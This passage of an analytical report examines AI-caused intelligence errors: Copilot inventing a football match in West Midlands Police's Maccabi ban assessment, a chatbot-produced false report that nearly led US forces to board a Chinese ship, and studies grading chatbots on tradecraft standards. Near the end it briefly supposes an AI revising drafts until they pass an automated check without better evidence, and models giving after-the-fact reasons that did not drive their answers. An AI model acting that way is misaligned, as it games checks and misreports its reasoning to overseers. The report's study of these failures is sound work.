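In January, Cooke could trace only the West Ham match to Copilot. Someone at the force told inspectors that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of the information in the gold commander's letter came from an AI search. The letter reached the safety group's chair six days before the group advised the ban, so AI may have contributed to the original advice even though the claim about the West Ham match did not.

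AI's contribution is hard to determine. The committee questioned the letter's claims that the Dutch had deployed 2,000 officers, that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder targeted Muslim communities, but did not specify which of them came from AI. The 2,000 figure also appears in the force's records of what the Dutch commanders said, so it may have had a human source. Officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies at the meeting on 16 October.

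Confirmation bias and AI errors can reinforce each other. Copilot could have supplied a false claim, and officers who already thought the fans were dangerous would have had less reason to question it. The wording of the query may also have mattered, because Copilot is more likely to say the fans were violent if the person asking assumes they were. The committee did not publish the query, so outsiders cannot check how it was worded.

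### Skipped checks and missing notes

The force had a dedicated intelligence unit that could have tested the claims, but some of the material in the report did not go through it. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. Cooke concluded that the force had therefore not properly validated all the material it relied on. Officers also failed to remove sensitive intelligence before giving the report to the safety group, and someone later leaked it to the media.

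Missing records make it harder to find out where the claims came from. Nobody recorded the video call with the Dutch police. The West Midlands officer who attended took handwritten notes, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. Participants now disagree about what the Dutch commanders said, and the inspector could not settle the matter. He also saw no evidence that officers had made notes at the time for several other key documents.

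The force kept poor records elsewhere too. Joyce (2026), in *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, named weak record keeping as a common root cause of problems across the organization. The auditors still judged the force's overall controls good and adequate, and they did not examine the football case.

### The chief constable's denials

Guildford twice gave Parliament a wrong explanation of where the West Ham match came from. On 1 December 2025 he told the Home Affairs Committee that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He also told the inspectors that the force did not use AI.

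He corrected himself in a letter on 12 January, confirming that the match came from Copilot. He apologized and said he had honestly believed his earlier answer, which was based on advice. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it. It found that the use of Copilot was unauthorized and that staff had not initially told him about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out.

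Guildford himself relied on a faulty briefing. In January he told the committee that he had "a note" on the use of AI and that the force had "got to the bottom of" the matter. Asking to see the original search would have been a better check than asking colleagues for another summary.

### How the claims spread

The safety group had little chance of spotting the errors from the police documents alone. Cooke thought officers had argued their case so strongly, and attended in such unusual numbers and seniority, that the group had almost no choice but to agree. The Home Affairs Committee held the group partly responsible, since the group's members could have checked the public record of the events in Amsterdam.

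Access to the original source did not always help. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told the committee on 1 December that he was "satisfied" with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, though he was still making inquiries. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate report that contradicted the force's account.

The police also used the report to write their main messages for the media. In interviews, officers focused on the fans' behavior and left out the wider risk of protest, although the safety group had considered both. In a video for officers working at the match, the silver commander said the decisions were "specifically" about the behavior of Maccabi fans. The force said it had left other factors, such as the risk to Maccabi fans, out of its 16 October press release to avoid raising local tension. US officials gave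 a similarly defensible reason for leaving the names of dissenting agencies out of the Iraq white paper, but in both cases the public got a one-sided account.

### The report measured against the tradecraft standards

ICD 203 does not apply to British police, but most of its tradecraft standards are relevant to this case. Its rules on sources require analysts to cite the most original source. An analyst following them would have looked for a record of the West Ham match and found none. Citing Copilot would not have met the requirement, because the information did not originate there.

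Two checks should have caught the 5,000 figure. A citation to the force's record of the Dutch briefing would have led readers to a different number. The gold commander had also written 2,000 two weeks earlier, so a reviewer who compared the two documents would have noticed the difference. ICD 203's duty to explain changes would not have applied, because it covers judgments rather than figures like this one.

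The third tradecraft standard would have required the writer to separate evidence from assumptions. This would have shown that the writer had pieced together, from several sources, the claim about links to the Israeli armed forces. It would also have raised questions about the phrase "apparently intentionally targeting", which describes the fans' motives.

Anyone comparing the report with the Dutch documents would have caught the claims about the river, the taxi drivers and the injured officers, and seen how few flag incidents there were. Citations would have helped only if someone had opened the documents. West Midlands Police could have caught the claim about Muslim communities by sending a draft to the Dutch police, who knew that most Muslim neighborhoods lay outside the area of the disorder. When the Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about details in the report in November, they did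 not recognize some of them. Cooke pointed out that this alone did not prove those details false, since the report also drew on other sources.

None of these checks would have fixed the report's imbalance, because a reader could have checked every sentence about Amsterdam without learning that local people in Birmingham might attack the visiting fans. Fixing it required an analysis of alternatives, including this one. The Home Affairs Committee found that the force had evidence of this threat but focused heavily on the danger from the fans when it briefed the safety group.

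The police also produced their fullest account of the evidence only after the group had given its advice. The American rules allow sources to be added later in a crisis, but the later version is supposed to document the original claims. The West Midlands report added new claims, some of which were false.

### Consequences

The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she no longer had confidence in Guildford, and he retired in January 2026, blaming a "political and media frenzy", according to The Jewish Chronicle. LBC reported that the force blocked all access to Copilot. The block prevents staff from repeating the mistake with Copilot, but most of the eight errors could have occurred without AI. The government replied to the committee in April and, according to a summary by the website Beyond the Vote, promised to explore stronger guidance for safety groups.

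The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) opened an investigation on 19 January. By 26 August the IOPC had notified five people that it was examining their conduct. Guildford, a second senior officer and a staff member faced possible findings of gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings, and the second officer allegedly failed to make sure the report was accurate. Two more senior officers faced possible findings of misconduct. The investigators had not yet decided whether anyone should face disciplinary proceedings.

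The IOPC's update misstates the order of events. It says the briefing presented on 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", but the safety group had already advised the ban on 16 October. The briefing could only have supported the decision to keep the ban. Someone who read only the update could wrongly conclude that the invented match helped cause the ban.

The inspectorate published its final report under Cooke's successor, Michelle Skeer. *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (Police Professional, 4 September 2026) describes the report's recommendations on AI. Chief constables should set up robust quality checks for risk assessments and intelligence products made with AI. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, should update its guidance on intelligence to cover AI. New guidance for safety groups, due by the end of 2026,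 should tell members and event organizers to declare their use of AI and have a person verify anything it generates.

Declaring the use of Copilot would have given the safety group reason to doubt the claim about the West Ham match, and perhaps some of the claims about Amsterdam, but it would not have revealed the false claims that came from people. Having a person verify the report would have helped only if that person had checked the original sources. Officers at West Midlands Police failed to do this even with official Dutch reports they had already read.

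## The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that an analyst had produced with an AI chatbot. According to the report, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Just before the operation, officials discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The false claim was the main reason for the operation, unlike the football match that Copilot invented in the West Midlands case.

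The incident became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Almost everything publicly known about it comes from the article's anonymous sources. The evidence is therefore much thinner than for the Iraq estimate or the West Midlands report, where official inquiries could read the documents and question the people involved.

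### From the manifest to the boarding party

The analyst worked at Special Operations Command, which oversees US special forces. The command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had provided intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its declared cargo. The analyst entered this intelligence into a chatbot, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot combined it with open sources and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

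Some claims in CNN's story have more sources than others, based on the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another person said military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The remark about war is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding, so it deserves less weight than the account of the preparations.

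News outlets changed some of these details when they summarized CNN's story. An analyst at Special Operations Command wrote the report and other officials discovered that it came from AI, but The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered this. The same article attributes the detail about aircraft to "the two other sources", which increases the number of witnesses from three to four. Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, makes the same change, and Ynet attributes both the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. These changes are small, but they appeared within a day in summaries of a single news story, and most of them make the evidence look stronger than it was.

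### Format as a false sign of reliability

The second use of AI, which put the finding in the standard format, may have mattered as much as the first. Anyone who saw the finding as a chatbot's answer would have known where it came from and might have expected mistakes. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) concludes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

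Readers have good reason to trust the familiar format of an intelligence report as long as it is difficult to produce without doing the checks. People who know how to write one have usually been trained in the rules for sources and uncertainty. Filling in the format by hand also takes effort, and a writer with nothing to put in the part about sources may notice the problem. But a language model can easily generate the headings, set phrases and measured tone from a single unsupported claim.

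Suppose, using invented numbers, that checked reports are right 90 percent of the time and unchecked reports 50 percent. While analysts check every report in the standard format, readers can expect 90 percent of them to be right. If half the reports then go unchecked, only 70 percent will be right, but they will all look alike. Readers who still expect 90 percent will be overconfident. Those who lower their expectation to 70 percent will be right on average, but they will trust the checked reports too little and the unchecked ones too much.

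The finished report needed to be checked against the manifest and the other original material. Comparing it with the chatbot's answer would not have exposed the error, because the formatting step could have preserved that answer accurately.

An official format has never guaranteed that a report is accurate. A human analyst can paste a guess into an old template, and Curveball's claims also reached American analysts as official reports. AI mainly reduces the effort and skill needed to make an unsupported claim look official. It may also make writers less careful. The analyst may have accepted the chatbot's answer out of automation bias, but nobody has reported what the analyst did to check it.

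### What a source description would have disclosed

It is not publicly known whether the ship report contained the source description that ICD 203 calls for. If CNN's account is right, an honest description would have covered the following points.

| Question | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| Where did the claim about weapons components come from? | A chatbot's answer to an analyst's question |
| What material did the chatbot use? | Intelligence about a manifest, open sources and signals intelligence |
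| How close were the sources to the cargo? | A manifest records what someone declared, and CNN's sources mention no inspection |
| Did the sources agree independently? | Only if the open and the classified material each pointed to weapons components before the chatbot combined them |
| Which part was a judgment? | The step from the material to "nuclear weapons components" |

The answer to the first question alone would probably have made a commander ask for the original documents. The last question matters because many industrial goods have both nuclear and ordinary uses. Analysts disagreed about this in the case of Iraq's aluminum tubes, even though they knew what the objects were. If the report had named the material on the ship and explained why it might be meant for weapons, specialists would have had something to dispute. Analysts weighing alternatives would have had to consider a civilian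 use.

ICD 505's requirement to tell recipients about AI use may not have applied to this analyst, because Special Operations Command is a military command, not an intelligence community agency. Officials apparently learned about the chatbot only when they investigated, so a disclosure would have given them new information.

A chatbot can also write the source description, so that part has the same weakness as the rest of the format. If the analyst had asked for a paragraph on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources, the chatbot might have written one that was fluent but wrong.

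### What is still unknown

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Its source called the report "entirely false", which suggests that officials ruled out weapons components, but outsiders can't tell whether the cargo was harmless. CNN also did not specify where the ship was bound, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP article in The Straits Times.

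The AI model is also unidentified, and CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The use of signals intelligence from government databases suggests it was a government system, since a public chatbot would not normally have access to that intelligence. The distinction may matter little for accuracy. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) reports that a former senior official described the government's internal tools to CNN as mostly copies of commercial products "wearing lipstick".

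The kind of error the chatbot made is also unclear. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026) describes a hallucination in which the chatbot "made up a conclusion". That is possible, but the chatbot could also have misread an ambiguous product name or matched the ship to intercepts about a different ship. These errors call for different remedies. The analyst's question may also have contributed, if it suggested that the cargo was suspicious.

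CNN reported that officials caught the error when they "dug deeper" shortly before the operation, but not who they were or why they did it, which is the most important gap in the account. If commanders always review the underlying intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the military's safeguards worked, though late and after some wasted preparation. Preparing an operation while others check the intelligence can be sensible when a ship is moving. If officials looked again only because one officer happened to have doubts, the outcome depended on luck.

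A check just before an operation also catches errors only in reports that lead to operations. Many intelligence reports lead to no immediate action, and officials may simply remember what they read. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, but they gave no number to compare with reports written entirely by people. The incident therefore can't show whether AI has made military intelligence less accurate overall.

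### Official responses

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN before publication. Afterwards, a Defense Department official told Ornedo that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning".

Within days, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking for investigations and for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine the incident. They also asked whether other serious AI targeting failures had gone undisclosed. The senators wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination", and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

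They argued that strong tradecraft standards should keep all AI-generated errors out of intelligence products sent to readers. No standard can achieve that, just as ICD 203 has not eliminated human errors. A more realistic standard would let readers see which claims came from AI and require someone to check those claims before anyone acts on them.

In late October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the ship incident in a letter to President Trump about the White House's use of chatbots. They asked for a closed briefing by 11 November, including on how the White House keeps records of AI prompts and responses, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. If these records included the analyst's question, the retrieved passages and the chatbot's answer, an investigator could see where the mistake about the ship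 entered. The National Archives advises agencies to keep AI results that they rely on for decisions, but lets them judge which uses are important enough to count.

### AI at the Pentagon

The Pentagon was encouraging its staff to use AI in this way before the incident. In December 2025 Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave military personnel access to Google's Gemini models. In his launch video he said they could use it to "conduct deep research, format documents and even analyze video or imagery" (quoted in Crooks and Liars, 2025). The analyst used AI for two of these tasks, research and formatting, though nobody has reported that the tool was GenAI.mil.

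In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI Acceleration Strategy intended to make the military an "AI-first" force. The memo announcing it promised to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models "at all classification levels", according to The Jerusalem Post. Officials told CNN that AI speeds up decisions in battle and that the United States must not fall behind China. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said in August that AI had sped up intelligence work enough for special forces to carry out missions that were impossible years ago. He also warned that hostile groups were using simple AI tools to undermine leaders' trust in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). The ship report, which came from an analyst in his own command, could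 damage that trust in the same way.

The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable and reliable and staff to exercise appropriate judgment. But CNN found that tools and safety procedures vary across the military and the intelligence agencies, with no single standard for verifying what AI generates. A commander who receives a report from another unit therefore may not know what checks that unit requires. This matters more for intelligence than for most office work, because intelligence reports are used by people far removed from those who wrote them.

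The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office responsible for putting the principles into practice had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. These figures are from about the time of the incident, but they do not show that a full staff would have prevented it.

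### Reports to Congress

Members of Congress read AI-written documents from the Pentagon too. In June 2026, Pentagon officials boasted of using GenAI.mil to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). By then 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using the platform, and the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had encouraged them to use it. The article's headline quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can".

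Drafting with AI can be harmless if officials supply the facts and check the result. The risk, as with the ship report, is that a legislator who receives a report in the usual form will assume that people who know the subject have examined the question and vouch for the answer. Congress often cannot see the files behind a report, and it uses such reports to decide on budgets and supervise the department. Many of these reports are not intelligence products, so ICD 203 does not apply to them.

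Some senior officials also ask chatbots directly. In their letter, Raskin and Garcia cite press reports that Trump "spent hours" talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in December 2025, and asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. People who ask a chatbot directly know where the answer came from, but the officers preparing to board the Chinese ship did not know the source of their information.

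## Chatbots graded against the intelligence standards

The report on the Chinese ship looked reliable because a chatbot had put it in the standard format. John Borek, who teaches intelligence analysis at the University of New Hampshire, and Seth Marcotte, a recent graduate of the program, tested whether chatbots can also meet the standards behind that format. They graded text from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the rating scale that ODNI uses for intelligence products and compared the results with those of human analysts. ODNI supported the study, which appeared in the International Journal of Intelligence and CounterIntelligence.

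According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the chatbots did worst on three tradecraft standards: describing the quality and credibility of sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions and judgments. They did best on analysis of alternatives, relevance and implications, and clear and logical argument.

Borek and Marcotte describe the weak areas as tasks that require "disaggregation of information", or taking information apart. To describe the sources properly in the invented report about army tents at Karsk, a writer has to notice that the story of a flood exercise came from an officer, reached the reporter through a truck driver, and may have been a lie. A language model writing a summary tends instead to merge passages from different documents into one smooth text.

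The university's announcement gives no scores and does not name the tasks, the model versions or the graders. It also omits whether the human analysts did better. That comparison matters because people find the same three standards hard, as the analysts who wrote the Iraq estimate did. A chatbot with a low score on uncertainty could still be as good as the average analyst.

### Newer models

Google and Microsoft update their chatbots often, so the results may already be out of date. Some weaknesses should be easier to fix than others. McMahon suggests instructing a model to distinguish between the information in its library, its assumptions and its judgments, and a more capable model should follow that instruction more reliably. He also suggests having the tool put a source's exact words in quotation marks, so that analysts can tell them from the model's own description.

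Better models help less with source descriptions, because the retrieved passages often lack the necessary facts. If the passages describe someone only as "a reliable source", neither a model nor a person can work out from them whether the source had a grudge. The best either can do is tell the reader that this information is missing.

*Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* (Santa Clara University, 2026) found a similar weakness when models labeled the sources in news stories. The models could usually identify the type of source, but they often missed the source justification, which is roughly the reason a story gives for relying on someone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89 percent on type but only 45 percent on justification, and no model scored above 56 percent on justification. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in early 2025, so newer models may do better on this test too.

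Other studies measure different abilities. The University of Virginia's *Testing Time* covers 13 models and finds that many struggle with the order of events. A summary that gets the order wrong can mislead, for instance by placing a warning about a source after the report that relied on it. In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) carried out a preliminary uplift study, which measures how much AI improves people's performance. They argue that models appear on track to automate strategic analysis by combining satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents in a single system that users can query. But an analyst who finds the right answer faster with AI may still describe its sources badly, so good uplift results would not imply good results on the tradecraft standards.

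In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of an Air Force wing consider language models exceptionally good at giving quick overviews, and ask how anyone could verify that the summaries comply with ICD 203. ODNI's rating scale is an obvious way to check, but it has problems.

### Agreement between graders

ODNI's evaluators grade a product as poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3) on most of the nine tradecraft standards. Two people grade it independently and discuss their results, and a third person checks the results. The *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapted the standards and the four grades to AI. Its grades measure how well a system explains the basis for its results, whereas Borek and Marcotte graded what the chatbots wrote.

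Such grades are useful only if different graders roughly agree. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018), tested this in two experiments, which they believed were the first on the subject. They used eight of the nine standards, leaving out the one on changes from earlier judgments. In the first, 41 postgraduate students graded 27 reports about hypothetical problems, with three students for each report. They had half an hour to study the scale but no training.

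The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. It is close to 1 when the scores mostly reflect differences between the reports, and close to 0 when they mostly reflect disagreement between the graders. In the first experiment it was 0.29.

For the second experiment, the researchers chose 13 of the reports that had produced the least agreement and recruited 36 new students. The students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, settling on grades for a practice report. Agreement then reached 0.61 for the ten reports that had three graders. The average gap between two graders of the same report improved less, falling from 5.4 points to 4.1 out of a possible 24.

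The improvement in agreement from 0.29 to 0.61 is uncertain. Both experiments were small, and both 95 percent confidence intervals include zero (−0.33 to 0.65 in the first and −0.10 to 0.89 in the second). The students who practiced together also graded the same report, so a lenient group would have given its report high scores and a strict group would have given its report low ones. This would have raised the measured agreement even if the reports were equally good.

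After the training, students agreed more about uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visual material, but they still disagreed substantially about sources, accuracy and logic. The chatbots' low grades on sources and high grades on logic in the New Hampshire results may therefore depend heavily on who gave them. For graders working alone, agreement was low and training made almost no difference. Marcoci and colleagues concluded that nobody should grade a product alone.

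### What a high score means

Evaluators can score reports consistently on a scale that measures the wrong thing. ICD 203 rests on the assumptions that a product that meets the standards is well reasoned and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Marcoci and colleagues found some support for the first assumption. After training, the students' scores correlated at 0.61 with ratings from more experienced evaluators, compared with 0.29 in the first experiment. But those evaluators belonged to the research project that had produced the reports, so their ratings were not an independent check.

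The researchers did not test the second assumption. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who call it a "massive institutional bet" by the intelligence agencies. The scale does not compare judgments with what later happened. For the standard on accuracy, graders choose between "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how firmly a product states its judgments. The claim that the Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program was false, but it was firm enough for this standard.

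Graders may also reward the appearance of good tradecraft. In later research by the same group, people who had used the scale felt that it encouraged box-ticking. To judge whether a text separates information from assumptions, a grader has to work out what the assumptions are, which can be difficult. Noticing a heading called "Assumptions" is much easier. Grading by such headings favors chatbots, just as the standard format favored the ship report.

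An overall score can hide serious weaknesses. Suppose a chatbot gets "fair" for sources, uncertainty and separating fact from judgment, and top marks on the other five standards that Marcoci and colleagues used. These grades are invented, but they follow the New Hampshire pattern. They add up to 18 points out of 24, or 75 percent. The researchers also tried a scoring system with minimum requirements, in which a report needs at least "good" on uncertainty to rise above the lowest of five categories, so this chatbot would stay in the lowest.

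The stricter system suits briefings better, since a clear argument does not make up for an unreliable source. But the students agreed even less when the researchers used it, with an intraclass correlation of zero in the first experiment and 0.49 after training. The system is no more precise, because small differences between graders can push a report into another category.

### The CIA's withdrawn reports

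Applying the standards can also lead to political disputes. On 20 February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products. The CIA announced that the products had not met the tradecraft standards and had not been independent of political consideration (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the intelligence agencies, had picked them out after reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade. An internal review led by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed with the board.

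The CIA released redacted versions of three of the reports, dated 2015, 2020 and 2021, before analysts had chatbots that could have written them. They cover pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic, and the role of women in white extremist movements. The announcement does not list which tradecraft standards each report failed, so outsiders cannot check the verdict standard by standard.

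Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, objected in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that this recommendation came from political appointees, when intelligence professionals should make such judgments. *Pulling Reports Playing Politics*, an article on the national security law website Lawfare, said the retracted analysis appeared sound. Several former intelligence officials who read the three reports also questioned the CIA's reasons, according to *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*.

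The critics do not settle the matter either, because the public has seen only three of the 19 reports, all redacted. A perfect score on the rating scale would not have settled it, since the scale does not cover independence from politics, which is a separate analytic standard. A report can describe its sources well and argue clearly even if someone chose its subject to promote a policy.

*When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* warns that the retractions could teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable. If an AI developer used the 19 reports as examples of bad tradecraft, a model might likewise learn to mark down certain subjects or conclusions instead of weak sourcing, and its users would see only a low score.

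### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The chatbots' good results on alternatives are the most surprising part of the New Hampshire study. To decide between two explanations, an analyst must know how reliable the evidence is and which parts of it are assumptions, and the chatbots lacked the skills to judge either.

The best-known method for the task is analysis of competing hypotheses, an eight-step procedure by Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then makes a table showing whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them gets little weight. The analyst looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence in its favor. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result depends on a few doubtful items, reports how likely each explanation is,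 and names future events that would change the conclusion.

A table for the tents at Karsk could look like this.

| Evidence | Flood exercise | Closing the crossing | Attack across the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| About forty tents near the crossing | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| An officer called it a flood exercise | Fits | Fits, as a cover story | Fits, as a cover story |
| No artillery in the satellite images | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
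| No report of an order to close the crossing | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |

The tents fit all three explanations, so they do not help to choose between them, even though they are the most striking fact. Only the flood exercise has no evidence against it. The analyst should check how reliable the last two rows are. If no agency has a source who would hear about an order to close the crossing, the lack of a report is only weak evidence against a closure, which becomes about as plausible as an exercise. A good next step is to look for pumps and boats, which the army would need for a flood exercise but not for a closure.

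Analysts using this method can still explain away almost any evidence as a cover story, as they did in 2002 when Iraq said its aluminum tubes were for rockets. The table also treats all evidence that fits an explanation as equally strong. Suppose analysts would expect to see no artillery in 90 percent of flood exercises, 80 percent of closures and 10 percent of attacks. If they considered the three explanations equally likely before seeing images with no artillery, they can divide each percentage by the total of 180 to get a 50 percent chance of a flood exercise, 44 percent of a closure and 6 percent of an attack. The table shows only that the images count against an attack. It also leaves out background knowledge, such as that the army holds a flood exercise there every spring.

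Experiments with human analysts give little reason to think the method makes them more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a task for which the researchers knew the correct probabilities. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it might make judgments less consistent and less accurate.

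There is also little research on similar techniques. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review of 12 structured techniques that intelligence agencies recommend. Researchers had studied only six, and had done credible studies of only three. One of those three had worked consistently. Another paper they cite suggests that the results were poor because dividing a hard judgment into many small ones creates more opportunities for error, and the errors accumulate. Even the table for Karsk contains 12 judgments.

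Chatbots can go through the steps quickly. A June 2023 article in Lawfare described using ChatGPT and Heuer's eight steps to analyze whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in its war with Ukraine. The prompts had to include background information because the model's training data ended in 2021, before the full-scale invasion. Current models can look up recent events themselves. They are also less likely than a tired analyst to skip a step, but they can still misjudge whether a piece of evidence fits.

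Graders using the rating scale cannot easily tell whether a model used the method or only imitated it, because they see only the finished text. A better test would be to change the evidence and run the model again. If researchers replaced "no artillery" with "several artillery pieces" in the Karsk report, a model that had weighed the alternatives should rate an attack as much more likely. If its main judgment stayed the same, the listed alternatives probably played no part in it. Researchers could give human analysts the same two versions to get a baseline.

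### Similar answers from different models

A list of alternatives is most useful when it includes something the analyst had not thought of. Chatbots may be worse at finding such alternatives than their long lists suggest. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 questions from real users with no single correct answer, and compared many models' responses to questions of this kind. Each model tended to repeat itself, and different models gave strikingly similar answers.

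The questions included requests for ideas and creative writing, so the effect could be smaller when a model is given specific evidence about a border crossing. Agreement is also not always a fault, since good analysts will agree too when the evidence clearly favors one explanation.

But the finding weakens the common safeguard of putting the same question to several models. Suppose each of two models misses the correct explanation 20 percent of the time. Both will miss it only 4 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20 percent of the time if they always make the same mistakes. In the second case, the analyst will also trust the result more because the models agreed. The president's daily articles on Iraq created the same false impression of corroboration when several of them relied on Curveball.

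Human analysts influence each other too, and most US agencies made the same mistake about Iraq's weapons. But the Energy Department's centrifuge experts disagreed about the aluminum tubes, and their dissent at least reached readers of the full estimate. If every agency wrote its first drafts with the same few models, the drafts could share a conclusion before any specialist had examined the evidence. Someone comparing them might mistake a tendency of the models for a consensus among the agencies.

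### The case for AI in intelligence analysis

The CIA has produced its first AI-written intelligence report, and it plans to have AI check analysts' drafts against the tradecraft standards. AI could do part of this checking well. It can find a sentence that contains both a likelihood and a confidence level, a report that mixes ODNI's two sets of probability terms, or a judgment without an endnote. Human editors can find these problems too, but they get tired and have less time for each draft.

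It is less clear whether AI can check that a source description is correct or that an expression of uncertainty is justified. Chatbots were weak at writing both in the New Hampshire study. Checking can be easier than writing, so they might still be useful as checkers, but the CIA would need to compare their verdicts with those of trained human graders. If AI also writes the drafts, it might revise them until they pass the check without adding better evidence.

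Supporters of AI hope it will change the analyst's job as well as speed up the writing. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that AI take in raw data, sort it by topics that analysts have defined, and update mathematical predictions. Analysts would choose the questions, examine the quality and biases of the sources, and decide how much weight to give different events. The article compares this to a trading desk, where analysts continuously revalue their positions. Leaving the assessment of sources to people makes sense given the New Hampshire results, but if updates arrive constantly, analysts may not have time to examine the sources behind each one.

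AI could also store the reasoning that a one-page briefing has no room for, including the table of explanations, the rejected alternatives and the passages behind each judgment, and let the reader open it. A reader of the Iraq estimate could then have traced the claim about 500 tons of chemical weapons back to analysts' guesses about a tanker truck. The Cipher Brief's article on tradecraft reform criticizes the present standards as still "rooted in the analog text era".

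Such an archive would help only if it recorded what led to the judgment. A model asked afterwards to explain its answer can give plausible reasons that had no influence on the answer, and people also invent reasons after the fact. The archive should therefore store the searches, retrieved documents and drafts as the work is done, rather than rely on a later account by the analyst or the model.

### The case for caution

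McMahon's main concern is who owns the analysis. He expects it will become harder to separate what a tool suggests from what the analyst thinks. He cites studies of office workers in which AI helped some people do better work, while others did worse because they used it for unsuitable tasks or accepted its output in place of their own judgment. He warns that the same habit could be catastrophic in intelligence work.

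He does not want agencies to give up AI. He proposes training all intelligence staff and setting up a permanent working group on how the tools affect the standards. He also proposes a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that a project has failed and look for the causes. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during a crisis, and another would work out how the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure. The existing standards came only after intelligence failures, so planning for one in advance would be an improvement.

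AI may also influence an analyst before drafting begins. Someone who asks a chatbot what the tents at Karsk mean, and gets three military explanations, may never consider that the tents could be for refugees. A supervisor who reads the finished report will not see how the chatbot's answer narrowed the search. Junior analysts could be especially vulnerable if they take their questions to a chatbot and so talk less with experienced colleagues, who would teach them to doubt an answer.

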